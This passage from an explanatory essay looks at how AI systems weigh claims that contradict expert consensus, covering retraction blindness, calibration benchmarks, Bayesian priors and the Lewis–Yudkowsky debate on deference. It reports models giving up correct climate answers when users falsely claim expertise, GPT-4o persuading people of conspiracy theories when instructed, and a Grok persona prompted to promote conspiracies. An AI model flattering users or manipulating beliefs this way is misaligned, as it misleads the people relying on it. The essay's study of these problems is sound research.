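The order does not define reliable information or make official statements the standard of truth. On most questions this makes little difference, but on vaccines and autism a supplier could reasonably follow either the CDC's current page or the experts who disagree with it. Because the government is the customer, however, suppliers have a financial reason to avoid contradicting it. They can largely show compliance by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and test results, which reveal what the developer intended but not whether the model's answers are true.

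### Retracted papers

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers, 30 times each. Journals had retracted some of the papers, and the others had raised serious concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a serious error, and the model rated most of the papers highly.

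The team also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. Some of these may have been right, because journals sometimes retract papers whose conclusions are correct. But some of the claims were known to be false, including one that researchers had disproved more than a decade earlier.

Weikuan Gu and colleagues ran a smaller test, asking the larger GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

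These results probably overstate how often current systems miss a retraction, because both models are now old and an assistant with web access can look up a paper's status. But they show that a model cannot be relied on to recognize a retracted paper from its training text alone, where a single retraction notice is outnumbered by years of citations and news reports that treat the paper as sound.

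### When the user insists

UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models in 13 languages on climate science, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026). The models answered 90 percent of neutral questions correctly, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026).

The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 of the models by simply disagreeing, falsely claiming to be experts, or presenting arguments with invented evidence. Repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection.

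Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the published report gives no results by model for this experiment. The average may therefore hide large differences between models. Illingworth put three false climate claims to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with the same three kinds of pressure, in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave way, when Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. With nine conversations per chatbot, this is little more than an anecdote, but it suggests that the problem is worse in some chatbots than in others.

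A model is sometimes right to give way when a user objects. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time, and its users object to 80 percent of its wrong answers but only 10 percent of its right ones. Among 1,000 answers, they object to 80 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so an answer that draws an objection has only about a 53 percent chance of being right. On everyday matters, such as whether a piece of code works, the model should take the objection seriously.

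People who object when a model rejects a dismissed claim often already believe the claim, so they will object even when the model is right. If users objected to 80 percent of both right and wrong answers, an objection would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a model that was 90 percent confident in its answer should stay 90 percent confident. The UNESCO researchers challenged only correct answers, so they measured how often models abandoned a correct answer. Testing whether models can tell good objections from bad ones would require challenging wrong answers too, and including some objections with sound evidence.

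### Confidence on disputed questions

Researchers can measure calibration easily only where they know the right answers. *SimpleQA*, a test that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Models consistently overstated their confidence when the team asked how sure they were. But the test leaves out disputed claims by design.

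One way around this is to compare a model's confidence with that of experts. In 2023 Lacombe and colleagues built the *ClimateX* dataset from 8,094 statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels many of its findings with a level of confidence. The best models matched the experts' label for up to 47 percent of statements, and they tended to be too confident about statements the experts had rated low or medium. The models are old, and the test measures only whether a model's confidence matches the experts', not whether the experts are right.

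Models can also make a finding sound firmer when they summarise it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared summaries by ten models with summaries by humans. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broader conclusion than the original paper supported. If a model turns "this drug helped these patients" into "this drug works", later research that only narrows the finding will look like a reversal.

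Models show a different kind of deference when they reanalyse data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached the published conclusion in 80 percent of 169 studies. On the 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalysed, the model agreed with the original conclusion in 95 percent of cases, while the humans agreed with it in 83 percent. The model's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but at only 0.11 with the human analysts' estimates.

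The closer match may not come from a bias towards published results, because the model had the original paper and was supposed to test its claim closely, while the human analysts could choose their own methods. When the researchers told the model to be critical instead of supportive, the share of effect sizes that closely matched the original changed by only 4 percentage points. Still, a model that stays close to the paper will find fewer of the cases where an accepted finding depends on the original researchers' choices than an analyst who might choose differently.

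### How conversations change belief in conspiracy theories

AI models can substantially change people's beliefs about dismissed claims. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk participants out of their belief in three rounds of written conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

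Belief in the chosen conspiracy theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. This last result matters most here because a model that could argue people out of any belief could also argue dissenters out of correct ones.

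Later experiments made that result look less secure. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, released in January 2026, Costello and colleagues had about 2,700 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. A version without safety training raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. People also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the theory.

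When the team told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less able to promote the theories. This suggests that truth has some advantage in these conversations, but only if the developer or the user requires the model to be accurate. Not every developer does. 404 Media reported that the hidden instructions for one of Grok's personas told it to convince users that conspiracy theories, such as one about a secret global cabal, were true.

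Someone persuaded by a model therefore needs to know what its instructions were. If the model could have argued equally well for either side, being persuaded is no evidence that the conclusion is right, just as a government's hand-picked document is no evidence for its policy. Being persuaded is some evidence if the model could use only accurate information, and so argues much better for true claims. The 2024 experiment is also in some tension with OpenAI's October 2025 rule, since most participants had not asked anyone to change their minds.

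### Who writes the answer key?

Every test of truthfulness needs an answer key, and the people who write it have to take most answers from accepted sources. The best-known early example is *TruthfulQA*, released by Lin, Hilton and Evans in 2021. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better.

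The team judged answers by whether they were literally true of the real world, and backed its own answers with sources such as Wikipedia pages and scientific articles. Declining to comment counted as truthful but uninformative. A model could therefore avoid a penalty for falsehood by giving a vague response instead of the accepted answer, but it could not earn credit for correctly contradicting that answer before the sources changed.

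This approach works well for popular misconceptions, where the experts are almost certainly correct. It works less well as a test of judgement about the experts themselves. Take an invented test of 1,000 accepted claims, 40 of which are false although nobody knows it yet:

| Model's behaviour | Score against accepted answers | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 1,000 claims | 100% | 96% |
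| Rejects 20 of the false claims and 10 true ones | 97% | 97% |
| Rejects exactly the 40 false claims | 96% | 100% |

The test ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. A developer who selected or trained models on these scores would remove the skill that could identify a mistaken consensus. The damage is limited because a model that rejected accepted claims at random would also score badly, as it should. Most models that disagree with the answer key are probably just wrong, but the test cannot distinguish them from the few that are right.

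Scoring stated probabilities has the same flaw. On the same 1,000 claims, a model that gives each a 96 percent chance of being true is perfectly calibrated overall. Scored against the truth, it gets a Brier score of 0.0384, slightly better than the 0.0400 of a model that is certain of every claim. Scored against the accepted answers, the certain model gets a perfect 0 and the calibrated one gets 0.0016. The overconfident model therefore wins by 0.0016, the same margin by which it loses when scored against the truth.

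Test writers could partly solve this by dating their answer keys, saving each model's answers and scoring them again years later, but this would be slow. If 9 percent of the key's answers were overturned within 12 to 17 years, as with the medical trial results described earlier, a test of 1,000 claims would contain about 90 reversals, by which time people would have long stopped using the models. It would be faster to train a model only on text written before a certain date and test it on claims whose fate is now known. Researchers could use a model trained on text up to 2010 to estimate how likely pentoxifylline was to fail, but they would also need to test it on treatments that lasted.

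## How should base rates enter an AI system's prior for a dismissed claim?

A claim that contradicts a consensus can be true only if the consensus is wrong. Its prior is therefore the product of two numbers:

prior = *r* × *s*

Here *r* is the chance that a consensus of this kind is wrong, and *s* is the chance that this particular rival claim is right if the consensus is wrong. Suppose *r* is 5 percent and *s* is 10 percent. Multiplying them gives a prior of 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200. If someone finds evidence that is 20 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 9 percent. The claim deserves a closer look, but it is still probably false.

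Critics of a consensus often have evidence against the accepted view rather than evidence for their own. The table shows how much this difference matters by starting from the same prior and adding evidence of equal strength in two ways. In the third column, the evidence is 20 times more probable under this rival than under anything else. In the fourth, it is 20 times more probable under every alternative than under the consensus.

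| Explanation | Before | Evidence for this rival | Evidence against the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consensus | 95% | 87% | 49% |
| This rival | 0.5% | 9% | 5% |
| Anything else | 4.5% | 4% | 46% |

In the last column, the experts are about as likely to be wrong as right, but the critic's own theory has only a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

A language model that answers one question at a time can easily give inconsistent priors. The priors of mutually exclusive rivals cannot add up to more than *r*. If five users ask about five incompatible theories and the model gives each a 3 percent chance, it implies at least a 15 percent chance that the consensus is wrong, three times the rate it started from. Added detail should also lower *s*. The claim that an agency hid an accident is more probable than the claim that it hid the accident on a named minister's orders.

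### Three claims, three priors

Suppose a critic says that a common operation, which nobody has tested in a randomised trial, does nothing. This claim only denies the accepted one, so *s* is 100 percent and the prior equals *r*. When researchers tested established medical practices, roughly a quarter to two-fifths failed, so 25 percent is a reasonable starting prior. Untested practices may fail more or less often, however. A critic who adds that a herbal remedy works instead has made a second claim, which needs its own, much lower prior.

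A claim about a hidden official act usually falls in between. If an agency's account is false, the agency may be hiding what the critics allege, or something else.

| Claim | *r* | *s* | Prior | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specific rival to a well-tested theory is right | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 9% |
| An agency secretly did what critics allege | 10% | 20% | 2% | 29% |
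| An untested medical practice does nothing | 25% | 100% | 25% | 87% |

The middle row is the least certain, because nobody has measured how often official accounts of secret matters are false. Studies that rechecked particular kinds of official findings reported failure rates from about 4 percent to about half. The same evidence puts the probability that the allegation is true at 14 percent if *r* is 4 percent, and at 69 percent if *r* is 50 percent. An honest answer would give that whole range.

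Unsuccessful searches are also evidence against the claim. If an independent inquiry had an 80 percent chance of finding the hidden act and found nothing, the 29 percent probability drops to below 8 percent.

### Choosing the reference class

The choice of reference class can change the answer more than the evidence does. Imagine a patient who asks whether a treatment that heart guidelines firmly recommend is useless, and who cites a new study with a likelihood ratio of 5. Each of these measured rates could supply *r*:

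| Reference class | Share that failed | Probability after the new study |
|---|---|---|
| Firm heart recommendations, directly reversed at the next revision | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Results of good trials, where the treatment later lost its apparent advantage | 4.4% | 19% |
| Established practices in published trials, counting only reversals that reviews confirmed | 13% | 43% |
| The same practices, counting all reversals | 24% | 61% |
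| Established practices in one journal's articles, 2001–2010 | 40% | 77% |

The treatment might belong to all of these groups, so membership alone can't settle which rate to use. Features that predict failure are a better guide. The upper rows fit best if several independent teams have tested the treatment in randomised trials, and the lower rows fit best if it rests on expert opinion and is now facing its first trial. Where the choice is unclear, a system can average the rates, weighting each by the chance that the treatment belongs to that group. For example, a 70 percent chance that it belongs with the 4.4 percent group and a 30 percent chance that it belongs with the 24 percent group give an *r* of about 10 percent. Choosing the group before reading the evidence on the claim itself is also safer, because anyone who wants a particular answer can find a group that gives it.

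How a claim was selected also matters. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific events. One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that certain drugs strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because the base rate for "this exact finding" was low, but researchers did show it.

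The model's reasoning would have been sound for a finding picked at random from everything scientists might discover. But these questions came from published results, some altered to make the correct answer no, and the correct answer was yes for about 43 percent of them. GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent, because it answered yes to an altered version of the same finding that was just as narrow but false.

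Users also ask AI systems about a selected sample of dismissed claims, the few that someone has defended. These may be better than the average rejected idea or just more entertaining, and no one has measured which.

### Evidence that experts have already weighed

A base rate for expert positions already reflects what the experts knew when they took those positions. If they had read a study and still rejected the claim it supports, multiplying the prior odds by the study's full likelihood ratio counts the study twice. Gregory Lewis (2017), a researcher on biological risks, makes this point in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on when to defer to others.

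An outsider often can't tell whether the experts have considered a study. For the rival with a prior of 0.5 percent, the evidence would raise the probability to 9 percent if the experts had missed it. If there is a 90 percent chance that they have weighed it properly and a 10 percent chance that they have missed it, the probability should rise only to about 1.4 percent.

The date of the evidence helps show whether experts have already considered it. A trial published last month may be news to the committee that wrote a guideline five years ago, but a study that specialists have argued about for decades probably is not. Scott Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex supports this distinction. He argues that when a consensus is overturned, established insiders usually do it, and fairly soon after the evidence appears. Lewis suggests that someone who thinks they have found something new could test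 it by publishing it and seeing whether specialists change their minds. Until then, he thinks, the best estimate is a cautious forecast of what specialists would conclude after seeing it.

### Should an outsider defer?

Lewis goes much further than warning against double counting, and argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than the opinion of one other equally capable person, and much less than the opinions of experts. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam still thinks the chance that a tree is an oak is 80 percent, and Beatrice thinks it is 40 percent. A stranger who knew only this would do best to say 60 percent. Adam and Beatrice also know this, so Lewis concludes that they should say 60 percent too.

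Averaging more people's judgments makes the result more accurate because their mistakes partly cancel. If 100 people make independent guesses with no shared bias, the average is typically off by a tenth as much as a single guess. Lewis considers experts far more reliable than laypeople. Their judgments should count for more because they have more information and have thought about the question for longer.

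He accepts that mavericks are sometimes right, but thinks they are wrong more often. He asks anyone who rejects an expert view because the experts are biased, "How are you better?" A critic of economists' political bias, for instance, may have the same bias and know less economics.

Lewis's averaging argument is weakest where experts share an error, since averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person. He acknowledges that opinions are often not independent, and that working out how to weigh them can be as hard as studying the question directly.

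The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposing side in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He asks whether the experts had good reason to get the answer right. In the book's first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he contrasts the stock market with Japan's central bank. Thousands of well-paid people look for mispriced shares, and anyone who finds one can profit from trades that correct the price. An amateur who thinks a big company's shares are obviously too cheap is therefore almost certainly mistaken.

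Yudkowsky also believed, after reading economists' blogs, that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Its governors received no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could profit by correcting its policy. A serious mistake could therefore last even if many outsiders saw it. The bank began a huge expansion of the money supply under new leadership, and the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3 percent.

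The example is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky calls it cherry-picked and notes that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism, so he was choosing between experts rather than defying them. One growth figure also can't show that the policy caused the recovery. Elsewhere in the book, he gives three general reasons why institutions fail: the people who decide don't benefit from deciding well, those who know better can't prove it to others, or everyone is stuck in a bad arrangement that nobody can gain by leaving on their own.

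In a reply to a reader, Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims that Yudkowsky needs: that a careful outsider could beat the experts on a fairly large number of questions, and that outsiders can tell which questions those are. Yudkowsky makes a reasonable case for the first, but the second is much harder to establish. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a response to Yudkowsky's book, points out that people have to choose among ideas that look good, without knowing which ones are. Suppose 5 percent of the ideas that a badly run field rejects are good, and an outsider is convinced by 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. Only about 17 percent of the ideas that convince the outsider will be good. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne likewise argues that amateurs can rarely tell which of two disagreeing groups of experts is more reliable, according to a review of *Knowing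 Our Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Much of Yudkowsky's argument can be used to choose *r*. It should be lower if anyone could win money or fame by refuting the accepted position, and higher if the people in charge lose nothing by being wrong. But bad incentives aren't evidence for any particular rival. If they triple *r* from 5 to 15 percent, a rival with an *s* of 10 percent still has a prior of only 1.5 percent. The effect is much larger for a claim like the one about Japan, because a central bank that has the money supply wrong is creating either too much money or too little.

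Lewis put the chance that cold fusion has ever occurred at about 1 in 100,000, and the chance that extrasensory perception is real at about 1 in a million. Base rates cannot support estimates this low, because no one has followed enough dismissed claims to measure rates that small. That much confidence has to come from what is known about the particular claim, such as failed experiments and conflict with well-tested physics.

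### When one model advises everyone

Human advisers make different mistakes from one another. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly endorsing some false claim, independently of one another. About 50 will mislead their patients, and a patient who asks a second doctor will probably hear the right answer. If everyone instead asks one AI system with the same 5 percent chance of error, then most of the time nobody is misled, but one time in 20 everyone is, and asking again doesn't help. The average number of people misled is the same, but relying on the single system is worse because when it is wrong, nobody is left to notice the mistake.

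This applies equally to a model that wrongly rejects a dismissed claim. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) warns that badly chosen standards of truth for AI could gradually make human beliefs harder to change, whether by accident or because a political group captures the body that judges what is true. It proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that systems of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false. Under that standard, a model that repeated a well-supported consensus would not be at fault if the consensus was later overturned. The paper also says AI systems should be free to propose unconventional theories, and it advises judges of truth not to rely heavily on precedent.

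Manipulative users can exploit a model's openness to doubt. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of accepting a bad argument for a false claim. A user who tries 100 variations has about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one endorsement, which they can publish without mentioning the other attempts. Arguments selected for persuasiveness are also weak evidence, like documents that a government has picked for release. A model should therefore estimate how likely someone would be to present this evidence if the claim were false, and it should not raise *r* just because a user alleges that the experts are corrupt.

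A slower problem arises when models and people learn from each other. In a small example from Lewis, Adam thinks a claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, and Beatrice and Charlie each think 40, so the fair average is 53 percent. But if Beatrice first moves to 60 out of respect for Adam, and Charlie then averages their two numbers with his own 40, he gets 60, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times.

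Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this effect with one AI system and many users. Each user makes private observations of some unknown quantity. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, and the users then treat that report as independent information, although it contains their own earlier beliefs. The AI learns from the updated beliefs, and the cycle repeats. With *N* − 1 users, the group becomes certain of a false answer if

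(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives to the AI's. At or below that threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both weights are just above 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues note that the weights probably shrink as the group grows, so a billion users would not necessarily make lock-in certain. If the AI gives each user a weight of 1 ÷ (*N* − 1), the number of users cancels out and the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than people.

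The evidence from real use is suggestive at best. Qiu and colleagues analysed messages people sent to OpenAI's GPT models and found that the variety of concepts in them dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. Changes in who used the service might also explain part of the pattern.

If experts have started to draft their reviews with a model's help, their agreement with the model partly reflects its own output. A developer who counted that agreement as independent support would underestimate *r*.

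### What a system believes, says and does

Lewis's remedy for double counting is to keep two probabilities separate: how likely a claim seems from the arguments alone, and how likely it is after allowing for what everyone else thinks. An AI system could report both. For example, it could say that the published evidence makes a claim look 30 percent likely, but that its overall estimate is 5 percent because specialists have seen the same evidence and reject the claim. Lewis thinks the first number is usually more useful to publish, because others can combine it with their own. But users may take that number as the verdict of a widely trusted model, so it should probably not appear alone.

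Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if what it says is true. They prefer to test for truthfulness, partly because it is hard to establish what a model believes. They also warn that if developers reward a model for repeating an official position and then check only that it is sincere, training could produce a model that believes the position and so passes the test. But testing for truthfulness is a problem for dismissed claims, because the answer key will usually contain the consensus. A system can avoid some of this difficulty by stating a probability and the reasons for it.

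Researchers have begun to test experimentally whether models believe what they assert. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses statements for a model playing Charles Darwin, and distinguishes those that people believed in about 1882 from those that Darwin would already have known were false.

Whether to act on a claim depends on the stakes as well as the probability. If a claim has a 9 percent chance of being true, acting on it makes sense when the benefit if it is true is more than about ten times the loss if it is false. An AI system that manages a laboratory's budget might reasonably pay for a cheap experiment on a claim it thinks is probably wrong. A 9 percent chance would not justify telling a patient to stop taking an effective medicine. A system can therefore help test a dismissed claim without asserting it, and most vindicated claims won acceptance through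 testing.

### Testing a model on old disputes

A good track record could settle much of the disagreement between Lewis and Yudkowsky, but few human contrarians have one. Researchers could create one for an AI system by training a model only on text from before some date, say 1930, asking it for the probability that claims experts dismissed at the time were true, and comparing its answers with what later became known.

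Telling a current model to disregard information from its training does not fully remove that information's influence. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and instructed them to use only what people knew before January 2023. The models still did much better on questions whose outcomes were in their training data than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

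A comparison of two models makes it unlikely that the later questions were simply harder. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions neither had seen, they scored about the same.

Old scientific disputes could raise the same problem. A current model may pick the winning side of a famous dispute only because it learned the outcome in training, so a correct answer would not show that it could have judged the evidence at the time.

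Several groups have now trained models only on text from before a set date. The largest described in April 2026 was talkie, trained on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measured how probable the model rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. *GPT-1905* is a smaller model whose training text did not include special relativity, so someone could ask it how likely the aether is to exist. For recent science, *SciTBERT* (2026) offers a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025. Those models fill in missing words rather than answer questions, so they would need further training to produce probabilities.

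Nobody appears to have run the full test on dismissed claims. The closest substitute is Wu and colleagues' work on recent scientific advances. The models they tested correctly predicted whether an advance would happen about half the time, while answering "no" to every question would have been right 57 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 identified the method behind an advance in 79 percent of multiple-choice questions. A model can therefore explain convincingly how a claim might be true even when it can't reliably predict whether it is. Newer models may do better.

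Keeping later knowledge out of a historical model is difficult. Talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. Such leaks come from misdated documents and from introductions or footnotes that editors added to old books. A historical model can also lack knowledge from before its cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of classical Chinese, began assigning lower probabilities to events even before its 1840 cut-off, because the court chronicles in its training text stopped in 1820 and officials compiled the next set only in 1856. A model whose training text stops in 1930 may likewise contain less about the disputes of the 1920s than a scientist of the time knew.

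Choosing the claims would be at least as hard. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 dated events, but a modern AI model selected them, and its selection favours events that are still well known. A list of dismissed claims compiled the same way would contain too many that proved right. Researchers would do better to sample from all the claims rejected in the textbooks and review articles of 1930, including those nobody has mentioned since.

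Some claims would also have to be split into parts before they are scored. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and drifted apart. *Quantum Abduction* (2025) notes that he was right about the drift but wrong about its cause. A low probability would therefore have been correct for his whole theory but not for the claim that continents move.

Finally, the Brier score, the usual score for forecasts, may barely improve when a model gets much better at identifying which dismissed claims will be vindicated. Suppose 10 of 1,000 dismissed claims were later vindicated. A model that gives every claim a 1 percent chance has a Brier score of 0.0099. A much better model picks out 100 claims that include 8 of the 10, gives those an 8 percent chance and gives the rest about 0.2 percent. Its score is 0.0094, only slightly better. The Center for Open Science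 separates the Brier score into the difficulty of the task, the calibration of the forecasts and their resolution, which is how well they distinguish events that happen from those that don't. A test on dismissed claims would need to report resolution separately, because the second model lets someone find most of the overlooked truths by searching a tenth of the list.
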